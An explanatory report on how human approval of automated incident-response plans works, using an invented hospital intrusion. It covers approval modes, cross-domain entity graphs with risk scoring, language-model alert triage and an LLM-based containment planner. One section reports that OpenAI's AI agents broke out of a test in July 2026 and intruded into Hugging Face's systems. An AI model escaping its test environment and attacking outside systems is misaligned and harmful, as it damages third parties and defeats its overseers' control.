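# Human approval of automated security response plans, and the integrated view of an incident

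## What is a security response plan, and at what points can a person approve it?

A security response plan is an ordered list of actions proposed for one computer intrusion, such as cutting a laptop off the network, locking an account or rebuilding a server. Security teams have long written these lists by hand, but software can now gather the evidence, draft the list and carry it out, so an organisation has to decide whether a person must agree before anything runs. In a hospital, for example, a wrong action can lock doctors out of patient records, while a delay gives the intruder more time to steal or destroy them.

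*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition of "incident" from American law. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the secrecy, correctness or availability of information or systems. An occurrence is also an incident if it breaks, or threatens to break, the law or an organisation's security rules. Most of what a security team looks at in a day turns out not to be an incident.

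### From first alert to restored service

The following invented case serves as the example throughout. An intruder takes control of a clerk's laptop at a hospital group and finds the password for an administrator's account there. The intruder then uses that account to open a file server that holds letters, staff rotas and ward documents for several hospitals.

The first sign reaches the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, sort incoming alerts. Tier 2 investigates and repairs, Tier 3 handles major incidents and searches for undetected intruders, and Tier 4 manages the centre. Suppose a Tier 1 analyst is on duty at two in the morning.

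Her screen shows information from two kinds of tool. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the laptops and servers, and it has flagged a program on the clerk's machine that reads stored passwords. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects logs from across the network and compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity. It raises an alert when it finds an unusual pattern, which may indicate an incident (Australian Signals Directorate, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms*, 2025). In a case-management system, the analyst opens a case, which is a shared record of the affected machines and users, the type of activity and its impact.

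When an administrator's account logs on to a file server at night, it may be an intruder, but it looks much like maintenance. The *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for federal civilian agencies, warns of a similar case, in which the suspected attacker may be a network administrator installing updates with remote tools. During analysis, the team builds a timeline, works out which systems the suspected intruder has touched and with what level of access, and revises its findings as new evidence comes in.

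The next step is containment, which stops an attacker from spreading or doing more damage. It includes isolating machines, blocking traffic and changing administrators' passwords. CISA asks responders to weigh how each measure affects the organisation's own services and the evidence. It also points to a trade-off between acting quickly and waiting, because some attackers watch the defenders. If the hospital isolates the laptop but leaves the administrator's account alone, the intruder learns that they have been detected and still has a working password. Waiting until responders know the full extent of the intrusion avoids that mistake, but it lets the intruder carry on in the meantime.

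Once containment holds, the team removes what the intruder left behind, such as malicious programs and extra accounts, and closes the weakness that let the intruder in. During recovery, the team restores or rebuilds the server, checks it, reconnects it for normal use and watches for signs of re-entry. Nelson and colleagues note that recovery used to take a day or two and now often takes weeks or months. A plan that covers both containment and recovery therefore includes some actions that are needed within minutes and others that can wait until morning or longer.

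### From fixed playbooks to drafted plans

Much of this work follows a playbook, a response procedure that a team writes in advance for a type of incident. Some playbooks are instructions for people. Others run on a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response), which carries out predefined steps when a specified event occurs. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples of such steps include quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials. Automatic response is older than language models, and so is the problem of wrongful containment, in which a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and isolate a legitimate user or system. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study that simulated automatic containment, gives the example of an engineer whom the software cut off during an incident.

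A fixed playbook gives people time to read it before an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that security staff, platform engineers, developers and lawyers all take part in deciding what to automate, and they can do this months before an attack. Fixed rules are also easy to test. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) argues that a team can inspect a deterministic rule, reproduce its result and try it on borderline cases, all of which are harder with a probabilistic decision.

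Playbooks have limited coverage because no team can write a detailed procedure for every situation, as Nelson and colleagues concede. The hospital group may have playbooks for an infected laptop and a stolen password, but neither will mention that this particular server holds the ward documents for several sites. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text from its input, can write a plan based on the evidence in the case at hand. Existing systems often do much less. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* describes a subsystem that pairs a rule engine with a language model on local machines. In the workflow the paper describes, software prepares the context and recommends an action, and an administrator accepts or rejects the recommendation.

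Nobody can review a drafted plan before the incident, because it is written only once the incident has begun. Any checking happens while the intruder is inside the network.

### The hospital's draft plan

The software proposes five steps for the invented hospital. The table shows what harm a mistake in each step would cause and whether the team could undo the step.

| Step | Cost of a mistake | Can the team undo it? |
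|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence by copying memory and disks | Copying the wrong machine wastes time while the intruder works. Restarting a machine before the copy loses what was in its memory. | The team can delete an unneeded copy. It cannot recover lost memory. |
| 2. Isolate the laptop | An innocent clerk cannot work. A real intruder may notice and change methods. | Yes, by reconnecting the laptop, though the intruder keeps the warning. |
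| 3. Disable the administrator's account | The real administrator loses access when the team needs her most. Automatic jobs that use the account, such as backups, may stop. | Yes, by enabling the account again and rerunning the missed jobs. |
| 4. Disconnect the file server | Wards in several hospitals lose their documents. | The connection, yes. Delays to patients, no. |
| 5. Restore the server from backup | Everything saved since the backup disappears. A backup made after the break-in may bring the intruder's tools back with it. | Only if the team first copied the server as it stood. |

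*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on limits for AI systems that build, defend and test software, treats an action as reversible if the organisation can undo it on a timescale it can tolerate. This is a better test for the steps in the table than how easy they are to undo. Reconnecting a server takes one command, so by that measure step four is as harmless as step two. But a hospital can probably tolerate an hour without one clerk's laptop, while it may not be able to tolerate an hour without ward documents. The answer may also differ between a Sunday night and a Monday morning.

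The steps also depend on one another. Suppose that step one copies only the laptop. Step five then overwrites the server, along with any trace of what the intruder read or took there. Each step looks sensible alone, and the plan as a whole destroys evidence that the hospital may need for its investigation or for the police. CISA tells responders to collect all the evidence before they begin to clean up, and Nelson and colleagues tell them to check backups for signs of compromise before using them. A careful approver would look for both checks in the draft. (The approver is the person whose agreement a plan or an action needs, whether an analyst or a manager from the clinical side.)

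### When the person acts

There are four ways to involve that person, and they differ in when she acts.

Under **prior approval**, an action does not run until a person agrees to it. Microsoft's *Configure automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes one level in the company's security product where proposed actions stay on a "Pending" tab until someone approves them. If nobody at the hospital answers, the file server stays online with the intruder still connected to it.

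With a **veto window**, an action runs after a set time unless a person stops it, so silence allows the action instead of preventing it. *A Glance into the Future of Human Computer Interactions* (2011), a short paper on levels of automation, describes the same arrangement for a system that chooses its own action. Suppose the hospital's analyst has five minutes to object before the administrator's account locks. If she spends those minutes on another case, the account locks and the log shows no objection, but nobody can tell from the log whether she agreed or never looked.

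With **after-the-fact review**, the action runs immediately and a person later confirms or undoes it. Microsoft's fully automatic level works this way when the software classifies a piece of evidence as malicious. According to *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*, the security team's remaining task is to review the completed actions. Review requires more than notification. On a ten-point scale of automation summarised in *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022), level seven requires only that the machine act and then inform the human. A message that the server restore has finished would meet that standard but leave the reader very little to decide.

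In **pre-authorisation**, a person approves a class of actions before an incident, within stated limits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls the permitted class an "action envelope". An accountable person sets the envelope, the machine acts at full speed inside it, and people audit the results afterwards. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and those that cannot wait are unavailable to the machine. In Microsoft's email protection, for example, an administrator chooses which kinds of malicious message clusters the software may remove without approval, but Microsoft still holds any cluster of more than 10,000 messages for review.

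Pre-authorisation depends on how precisely its limits are worded. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026), which deals with the computers that run industrial equipment, proposes a catalogue that specifies, for each action, the assets it affects, its side effects, the approval it needs, its maximum duration and how to reverse it. Increasing passive logging on one named gateway for 30 minutes is a defined action, but "block suspicious traffic" is not, because it doesn't specify which traffic, between which machines or for how long. The hospital might pre-authorise isolating any office laptop for up to an hour, but exclude machines in operating theatres.

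A single plan can use several of these forms. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a software agent in a SOC, lets the agent gather evidence freely and log what it did. Reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, runs after a second software component has checked the agent's reasoning. Other commands cannot proceed until an analyst presses an approval button. At the hospital, this design would probably let step one run unattended and hold step five for a person to approve. People will disagree about the steps in between, and a scale of autonomy levels is of limited help in settling those disagreements.

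People tend to call all of this "human in the loop", but the phrase doesn't make clear which form of approval a system uses. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, uses it strictly, for a system that cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation, which is prior approval. Others use it for any system that needs human interaction somewhere, which could cover all four forms. "Human on the loop" is also unclear. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies it to software that decides for itself within predefined, reversible limits while a person supervises. This is close to pre-authorisation, but many readers would expect the phrase to mean that a person has a chance to veto.

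Product labels can mislead people about which actions need approval. One Microsoft setting is called "Semi – require approval for any remediation", but Microsoft states that choosing the semi-automatic level allows "automatic attack disruption", a separate feature that contains attacks in progress, to act without manual approval. A hospital manager who picked that setting because of its name could wrongly believe that a person must approve every action, including the most urgent ones.

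### Approving a plan, an action or a rule

Approvals differ in what they cover as well as when they happen. An approver who accepts the hospital's whole plan makes one decision about five steps. She can notice that step five would wipe the server before anyone has copied it. But she may also approve disconnecting the server without examining that step closely, because the first three steps looked fine.

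Approving one action at a time guards against that, but it requires five interruptions, perhaps to five different people. An approver who sees only "restore server from backup: yes or no?" has no reason to ask what step one copied. A person can also approve a rule in advance, such as "isolate any office laptop on strong evidence of password theft". She never sees the clerk, the laptop or the evidence, so she judges a class of cases and accepts that some will go wrong.

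Approval of a whole plan can also become outdated. If someone approves a plan at ten past two and the team discovers at half past two that the intruder has reached a second server, the plan no longer fits the incident. CISA has responders return to analysis whenever new signs of compromise appear, and it would be sensible for the approval to lapse at the same moment. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* recommends recording the administrator's decision separately from the technical result, because an approved action can still fail, for example through a firewall error. Without the second record, the hospital might believe that it had disconnected a server that was still communicating with the intruder.

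One remaining question is who decides. Nelson and colleagues expect an organisation's policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leaders may hold the authority over high-impact actions such as shutting down a critical service. In a hospital, the night-shift analyst may understand the attack but not know which wards depend on the file server, while the duty manager who knows the wards lacks the technical knowledge to recognise an attack.

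The other is what the approver can see. The laptop, the administrator's account and the file server each produce their own logs, often in separate tools. Unless a person or a program combines those records, the approver sees three apparently unrelated anomalies and a request to take a hospital server offline.

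## How do machines build one view of an incident from separate systems?

The hospital's evidence comes from three domains. A domain is an area with its own logs and tools, such as laptops, accounts, email, cloud services or industrial equipment. Besides the alert from the clerk's laptop, the account system shows her account active at an hour when she is normally asleep, and the file server shows the administrator's account opening hundreds of folders.

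An integrated incident view is one account of an incident that a person or a program assembles from several domains. Analysts can build one manually by copying a machine's name from one tool and searching for it in the next. Software collects the events, works out which ones concern the same person or machine, links them, adds up the weak evidence and presents the result as one incident with a timeline.

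### Collecting events and working out whom they concern

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measures most of these steps separately. It is a November 2026 preprint by a single author, Jérémy Canale, so its numbers still need confirmation from other groups. Canale simulated a company with 200 staff, 343 devices and 35 log sources, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The simulation produces about 415,000 events a day, or roughly 2,000 per person. An event is a single log entry, such as a logon or the start of a program, and almost all are harmless. In one two-day run, about 422,500 events a day produced 4,732 signals (events or patterns that deserve some suspicion), which the later steps reduced to 85 alerts.

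Detection time depends heavily on how often the logs arrive. When Canale's software released its alerts immediately, the median time to detect an attack was 3 seconds. With five-minute batches it was 260 seconds, and with hourly batches it was 2,330 seconds, or nearly 39 minutes. If the hospital's file server sends its logs to the SOC once an hour, faster approval will not recover the time lost before detection.

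The logs also use different names for the same things. The laptop's log identifies a machine by its serial number, the account system records a username and the file server records a session. To connect these records, the software needs lookup tables, most importantly a device inventory that lists each machine's owner. When Canale withheld the inventory in one experiment, the software still found about as many attacks. But false alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day because the software treated a laptop and its owner as unrelated, assigned half the evidence to each and raised alerts on both.

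This step would probably be harder in a hospital than in Canale's simulated company. The simulated staff have their own devices, but twenty nurses may share one ward computer, and the software can't use an inventory to identify which of them was typing.

### Linking the evidence and adding it up

Once the software has matched the names that belong together, it can build an entity graph, a network that links the people, accounts, devices and services that appear in the same events. If one log entry contains both the clerk's laptop and the administrator's account, the software links them. *SENTINEL-RL* keeps such a graph of machines, users, services and parts of the network, and records a time for each link. When an alarm goes off, the software retrieves everything within two links of the suspicious machine. From the clerk's laptop, the first link leads to the accounts that have logged on there,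 including the administrator's. The second leads to other machines those accounts have used, including the file server.

A link in the graph means only that two things appeared together. Canale points out that the graph has no causal direction, so it connects the laptop to the administrator in the same way whether an intruder stole her password or she was repairing the machine.

The software then has to decide how much suspicion each signal deserves. In the version that Canale recommends, a signal starts with a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the software discounts it according to how often its rule fires:

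w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here *f* is the number of times the rule fires each day. A signal with a score of 0.9 whose rule fires five times a day gets a weight of 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. If the rule fires eighty times a day, the weight is only 0.1. With this discount the software raised 30 false alarms a day, compared with 290 under a milder discount, and it found the same share of attacks.

Each person, account or device has a risk *r*, which starts at zero. Every new signal updates it by a rule called noisy-OR:

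r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Here (1 − r) is the remaining doubt that anything is wrong, and a signal of weight w multiplies that doubt by (1 − w). Two signals of weight 0.6 on the same laptop leave a doubt of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the risk is 0.84. The risk can approach 1 but never exceed it. Canale's system raises an alert for an entity when its risk reaches 0.7 and either two different signals agree or one signal has a weight of at least 0.5.

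At the hospital, the three signals fall on three different entities: the laptop, the clerk's account and the administrator's account. Suppose that each signal has a weight of 0.6. Scored separately, all three entities stay below 0.7 and nobody hears about any of them. Suppose also that the administrator once repaired this laptop while the clerk was logged on, so that older events already link all three. In Canale's graph a signal also adds 40% of its weight to each neighbour, which here is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The laptop's risk then builds up as follows:

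| Evidence counted | Risk of the laptop |
|---|---|
| Its own signal | 1 − 0.4 = 0.60 |
| Plus the clerk's account | 1 − 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.70 (0.696 before rounding) |
| Plus the administrator's account | 1 − 0.4 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.77 |

The laptop's score is just below the threshold with two linked entities, and the third puts it over. The same calculation puts both accounts over the threshold, so the software raises three alerts about one intruder.

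The result depends on timing, because risk in this system halves every six hours. If the same three signals came six hours apart, the highest risk any of the three entities reached would be 0.67, and there would be no alert. A longer half-life would catch this slower intruder, but risk from harmless unusual events would also last longer. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24 hours in a version without the graph, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

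Almost everyone at the hospital uses the file server, so one odd event on it could raise the risk assigned to hundreds of employees at once. To prevent this, Canale's graph stops any entity with more than 150 neighbours from passing risk on.

Canale warns that these risk scores rank alerts and are not probabilities, so a score of 0.77 does not mean a 77% chance of an attack. An approver who sees "risk: 77%" next to a request to disconnect the file server cannot tell from that number how often such alerts turn out to be real.

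### Presenting one incident with a timeline

The analyst still needs a single account of what happened, and in what order. In 2020, Microsoft published an example based on an attack its own researchers staged. It began with an email whose link installed a malicious program on one employee's device. On that device, the attackers found a helpdesk worker's login details, and they then moved to a second device. From there they reached the organisation's cloud storage, where they altered a shared document and sent other staff links to it.

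Microsoft's email protection, device protection and account protection each detected part of this attack. The software matched the link in the email to the device where someone had clicked it. It then connected the misuse of the helpdesk account to that device and added the later logons to the same incident. Some of those logons had looked too ordinary to cause an alert until the software connected them to the earlier events. The finished incident listed the affected people and devices and marked where the malicious activity began.

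Even in the vendor's own demonstration, an analyst had to start a prepared search, with one click, to find the altered document. The search showed that somebody using the employee's account from Sweden replaced a file while the employee was working in Great Britain.

Canale's system does not take this step. It raises separate alerts on the laptop and the two accounts, and Canale merely suggests merging alerts whose entities are connected in the graph. This may be difficult in a hospital where everyone uses the same file server, because a chain of links can connect almost any two entities. Merging too few alerts leaves the analyst with three separate records, while merging too many gives her one large incident in which a virus on a receptionist's computer and the theft of an administrator's password look like the same attack.

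### How much the links help

To find out what the graph contributes, Canale ran the same attacks through the same detection rules twice, once with risk passing between linked entities and once without. Canale sorted the attacks, which were of 26 types, by how many layers of the company's systems they touched. The simulation has five layers, including staff devices and logins, administrators' tools, and the servers that run the company's services. The comparison allows ten false alarms a day because a team can read only a limited number.

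| Canale's measurement | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found that cross two or more layers (121 cases) | 62% | 81% |
| Attacks found that stay in one layer (238 cases) | 63% | 66% |
| Files an analyst opens per detected attack | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Attacks found by reading the ten highest-scored files each day | 21% | 46% |

The links raised the number of cross-layer attacks found from about 75 to about 98 out of 121. They made little difference for other attacks, which makes sense because an attack that stays in one system leaves its evidence in one place. This is good evidence for joining domains, at least in a simulation.

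The third row shows the graph's drawback, which is more files to read per attack. A "file" is everything the software has raised about one person, device or other entity within 24 hours, so an attack that touches several entities fills several files. Even so, a team that has time for only ten files a day finds more than twice as many attacks with the graph, because the graph puts real attacks nearer the top.

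Canale's simulation favours the graph because it logs every layer and almost every event carries the identifiers that the software needs. It also includes about 35 attacks a day on a company of 200 people, far more than a real company would face, so most of the files contain something worth finding. In a real SOC, false alarms would take up a much larger share of the day.

Attacks are also harder to detect at larger scale. Canale tested a related version of the software, which combines signals without the graph, with ten times as many people and ten times as much traffic. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks the software found fell from 62% to 32%. The cause was the tenfold increase in innocent activity around each attack, not a lack of computing power.

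New kinds of attack are a bigger problem. Canale adjusted the detection rules using 16 of the 26 attack types and wrote the other ten afterwards. The complete system, which adds a language model at the end, found 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 of the new ones (17%). Passing suspicion along links cannot help if no rule produces a signal. A hospital that bought such a system because of the 81% figure would be protected mostly against kinds of attack that were already known.

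The results on real logs are worse still. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States has released 58 days of its own logon records, which include the activity of a "red team", testers who act as attackers. Within a limit of ten false alarms a day, Canale's systems found the red team only once, in an alert with evidence from 19 of the 169 attack cases. That alert appeared only after Canale added another model trained on the links themselves. The logon records are a single source and come without an inventory, so there was little to join. On detailed records from one computer in a US military research programme, the graph found all three labelled attacks within minutes, but with 109 false alarms a day.

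*SENTINEL-RL* reports much better results on the Los Alamos data. Of the events it flagged, 91% were real red-team activity, and it caught 87% of all such activity. The two studies measure different things, though. *SENTINEL-RL* scores its verdicts against labelled events from the last eight days of the data and does not report how many false alarms a team would face each day. Its success suggests that real logon records contain more usable evidence than Canale's software extracted, but it doesn't show whether looking for that evidence would be practical for a SOC.

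### What the view can leave out

A tidy timeline can omit events from an attack, and an approver may wrongly assume it is complete. Canale measured what share of an attack's events appeared in the alerts that detected it. The average was 58% with the basic graph and 46% with the discounted scores but no graph. At the hospital, the alerts might cover the laptop and the administrator's account but omit a second server that the intruder opened for a minute. A containment plan based on those alerts would not cover that server.

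Some attacks never enter the view. In Canale's simulation, several kinds of data theft showed up only as an unusually large volume of reading or copying in a single log, and no system that kept false alarms to a manageable number detected them. Canale then added a measure of normal volume for each hour of the day, because nightly backups also copy large amounts of data, and the software found 29 of 39 such cases. Canale wrote this fix after seeing the gap, so we can't tell from the result how many similar gaps remain.

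Software can also discard an attack it has already detected. Many designs use a language model to close alerts that look harmless, so that analysts have fewer to deal with. Canale tested two of Google's Gemini models in this role. They closed about 90% of the false alarms, but of the 39 attacks that earlier steps had detected, the larger model left 12 (31%) with no alert and the smaller one left 17 (44%). Analysts would not have heard about those attacks, so no response plan would have followed.

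Canale then applied a fixed policy that let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk was below 0.9. With the smaller model, the number of lost attacks fell from 17 to 11, which is still more than a quarter of the detected attacks.

A more complete design did much better. It sent the most serious signals directly to analysts, used the entity graph to score the rest, and used the model only on what remained. Over three simulated periods, the detection steps found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 would reach an analyst regardless of the model's output, and the larger Gemini model filtered out none of the other 25. In three new periods that Canale generated afterwards, it filtered out four attacks.

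The policy explains only part of the result, and the graph had a larger effect. When Canale removed the policy but kept the graph, the model lost four attacks in the first three periods. In one of those periods, 37% of all attacks reached analysts when the model read alerts scored without links, compared with 67% when it read alerts from the graph. Duplicate alerts seem to be the reason. The model closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of real attacks, but each of those attacks had also raised another alert that stayed open. Duplicates take up analysts' time, but they also give analysts another chance to see an attack when a bad filter closes one of its alerts.

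If the software merges all the alerts about one intruder into a single incident and a language model then closes that incident, no other alert about the intruder remains open. Canale did not test merged incidents, but it would be prudent to require a person's agreement before a model closes one.

Attackers can also influence some of the evidence that a model reads, so a filter may do worse against an attacker who adapts to it than against the attacks in an ordinary test. In the complete design, the detection steps missed more attacks than the model did, losing 82 of the 209 before the model read anything.

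### Does it save time, and does it cover industrial equipment?

An analyst who starts with a joined account should finish sooner than one who has to build it herself, but measurements of the time saved are hard to find. Microsoft says that its software saves time but gives no figure. Arctic Wolf, which runs security monitoring for other companies, claims in a press release on ITWeb that its combination of AI agents and human analysts resolves cases 15 times faster. The company doesn't say what it timed or what it compared the result with, so the figure is weak evidence.

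*SENTINEL-RL* reports a median time of 6.33 seconds, over 100 laboratory runs, from the first warning sign to a written recommendation on the analyst's screen. Finding the relevant part of the graph took 0.08 seconds, and writing the explanation took 3.78. According to the paper's summary, the cycle includes human approval, but the table of timings has no entry for a person reading or deciding anything. So the figure measures how quickly the machine prepared a recommendation, and the hospital's analyst would still have to read it and decide whether to believe it.

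A better test would give the same incidents to two groups of analysts, one with the joined view and one with the separate tools, and compare the time they took and the mistakes they made. None of these three sources reports such a comparison. Canale simulated the time to containment, but that experiment varied who made the decision and kept the evidence the same.

There is even less evidence on combining office systems and industrial equipment in one view of an incident. Canale's simulated company has laptops, data centres and cloud-style services but no machinery. Microsoft's example covers email, devices, accounts and cloud applications, while *SENTINEL-RL* uses logon records. A hospital has ventilation controls, power systems and laboratory equipment, which an intruder might reach from an office laptop.

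The graph may have trouble linking events across that boundary, because it depends on identifiers that appear in more than one log, and some industrial controllers accept commands without recording who sent them. The chain from the clerk's laptop might then stop at the last office computer before the ventilation system. Canale's experiment with the missing inventory suggests that this would split the evidence and cause more false alarms, but the experiment used office devices, so its results don't measure the effect on industrial ones.

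### When another organisation holds part of the evidence

All of this assumes that one organisation has all the logs. In July 2026, the evidence of an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was split between two organisations. The intruders were AI agents that belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had broken out of a test. Hugging Face had the records from its own systems, and OpenAI had the records of what its agents had been doing.

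| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 to 13 | The attack takes place |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction |
| 30 | Hugging Face corrects what the reconstruction said about third parties |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents and said that the company had used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack. The company did not yet know whose agents they were or whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack and reported it to the police before OpenAI came forward five days later. So a defender can contain an attack on its own systems without knowing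 who is behind it. If Hugging Face had known earlier whose agents they were, it could also have asked OpenAI to switch them off.

The amount of evidence made the incident harder to reconstruct. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and that Hugging Face said such attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Even failed actions leave records, and somebody has to work out whether they mattered. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, and OpenAI (2026) says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it check what the models had done in both companies' networks. According to Arctic Wolf's press release, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, later spent six days at OpenAI and needed AI tools to make sense of the agents'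 transcripts.

Some accounts date the attack to 11 to 13 July, but the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that the hacking ran from 9 to 13 July. It also reports that one agent was in Hugging Face's system about two and a half days before it carried out the 17,600 actions, so the accounts may differ because they start from different stages of the intrusion. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected its reconstruction, changing the length of the campaign and the description of the datasets involved.

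Corrections like these are normal in an investigation, but they matter to anyone who must approve a plan early. Suppose the hospital's timeline puts the break-in on Saturday, and the plan restores the file server from Friday's backup. If an outside company that maintains the laptops later finds that the intruder arrived on Thursday, that backup may contain the intruder's tools.

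## How does a machine write a containment and recovery plan?

The simplest way is to follow a fixed playbook, which works as a decision tree. Software asks a question about the incident, follows the branch for the answer and runs the action at the end of it. A tree for the invented hospital might have three questions:

1. Is the affected machine an office laptop? If so, isolate it.
2. Has someone used an account at an hour when its owner does not work? If so, disable the account.
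3. Is the affected machine a server? If so, look it up in the list of critical systems. If it is on the list, call the duty manager. If not, disconnect it and restore it from last night's backup.

The tree handles the clerk's laptop well. The second question also leads the software to disable the administrator's account, which stops the backups that run under it, because no branch checks for automatic jobs. The third question leads to the most harm. Suppose an engineer entered the file server in the inventory years ago as storage for letters and rotas, before the wards began to keep documents there. The server would be missing from the critical list, so the software would disconnect it without calling anyone, then restore it and overwrite the evidence.

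The hospital can add a question for each of these gaps, but every yes-or-no question can double the number of endings in the tree. Ten questions allow up to 1,024 endings, and somebody must write and test an action for each.

In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) describe a planner they built that uses a language model to write a new plan for each incident. They released its code, training data and model.

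### From logs to a list of actions

The planner starts from DeepSeek-R1-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 671 billion in the full DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model runs on a few graphics cards, so a hospital could keep its logs in-house.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples of the task. Each example pairs an incident's logs with an instruction, a correct answer and the reasoning behind it. Some instructions ask for the next action, and others ask how far the response has progressed. The paper describes 68,000 incidents, but only 500 examples come from attacks the researchers ran on their own test network. Two general-purpose models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, generated the rest by imitating those 500. The planner therefore learned mostly from invented incidents, and its training data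 could contain any mistakes those two models tend to make.

When an incident occurs, the software picks identifiers out of the logs, such as the reference number of a known vulnerability. It looks them up in an online threat database and adds what it finds to the logs. In the paper's example, a model trained on data up to 2020 is used on a vulnerability from 2021. The lookup allows the model to propose the specific fix, when it could otherwise only suggest isolating the machine.

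The planner tracks progress with six yes-or-no entries: whether the team has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, closed the weakness and restored service. All six start at "no". At each step the model proposes three candidate actions and simulates what would follow each one. It predicts which entries would change to "yes", proposes another action, predicts again, and continues until all six are "yes". It does this three times per candidate and counts the actions. The planner then picks the candidate *a* with the smallest value of

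Q(a) = 1 + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)

Here *s* is the current state of the six entries, *s′* is a state that the action might lead to, and *p* is the model's predicted probability of reaching *s′*. The 1 counts the action itself, and *J* is the number of further actions the model predicts from *s′*.

Suppose the hospital has isolated the laptop and copied the evidence, but the intruder still controls the administrator's account. The model expects five more actions once the attack is contained, and seven if the next action fails to contain it. With invented probabilities, two candidates compare as follows:

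| Candidate | Predicted chance of containment | Expected number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the administrator's account | 80% | 1 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.4 |
| Disconnect the file server | 90% | 1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 6.2 |

The planner disconnects the file server because this saves a fifth of an action. The formula counts each candidate as one action, so it ignores the difference between inconveniencing an administrator and disconnecting a server that provides documents to wards in several hospitals.

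### Results on paper

Hammar and colleagues compared the planner with three general-purpose models on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, plus five false alarms for which they report no separate results. The datasets contain logs but no response plans. In a follow-up, *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu explain that they wrote the correct plans themselves, using the datasets' records of each attack.

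| Method | Actions until recovery | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 13.5 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.2 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| o3 | 17.3 | 12.3% | 4.2% |

The paper calls the first column "recovery time" and claims a reduction of up to 22%. That figure is relative to o3, and the reduction relative to Gemini, the best baseline, is 17%. The column counts actions rather than minutes, with a penalty for unnecessary steps. Isolating a laptop takes seconds, while examining a server for evidence can take hours, so a plan with fewer actions may still take longer. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), which describes a related planner, reports a 23% reduction and lists more realistic estimates of how long actions take among the improvements its evaluation needs.

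The difference in failed recoveries between the planner and Gemini means little because it is within the variation between repeated runs. But the planner's parts clearly matter. The average rose to 25.7 actions without fine-tuning, to 20.9 without the simulation of outcomes, and only to 14.7 without the threat lookup.

Hammar and colleagues also argue that their plans are better than playbooks because they fit the incident and need no expert to set them up. The follow-up adds that a generated plan is two or three pages long, while a playbook is often more than forty. These points are reasonable, but neither paper tested a playbook on the same incidents. For a familiar attack, a short generated plan might be no better than the two relevant pages of a playbook the team has already rehearsed.

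### The bound on hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it produces something plausible but wrong. Hammar and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which an action is hallucinated if it doesn't change the expected number of actions remaining. Patching a weakness that doesn't exist is hallucinated in this sense, but disconnecting the ward documents isn't, because it brings the incident closer to its end.

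They prove two results about such actions. The first concerns cases where at least one of the candidates is useful. The planner is then certain to choose a useful action if

δ > 2η × J_max × (J̃_max + 1)

In this condition, δ is the smallest number of actions that any useful action saves. J_max is the longest expected recovery from any state, and J̃_max is the model's estimate of it. η is the error in the model's predictions, from 0 (perfect) to 2. The proof also assumes enough simulations for their average to be accurate.

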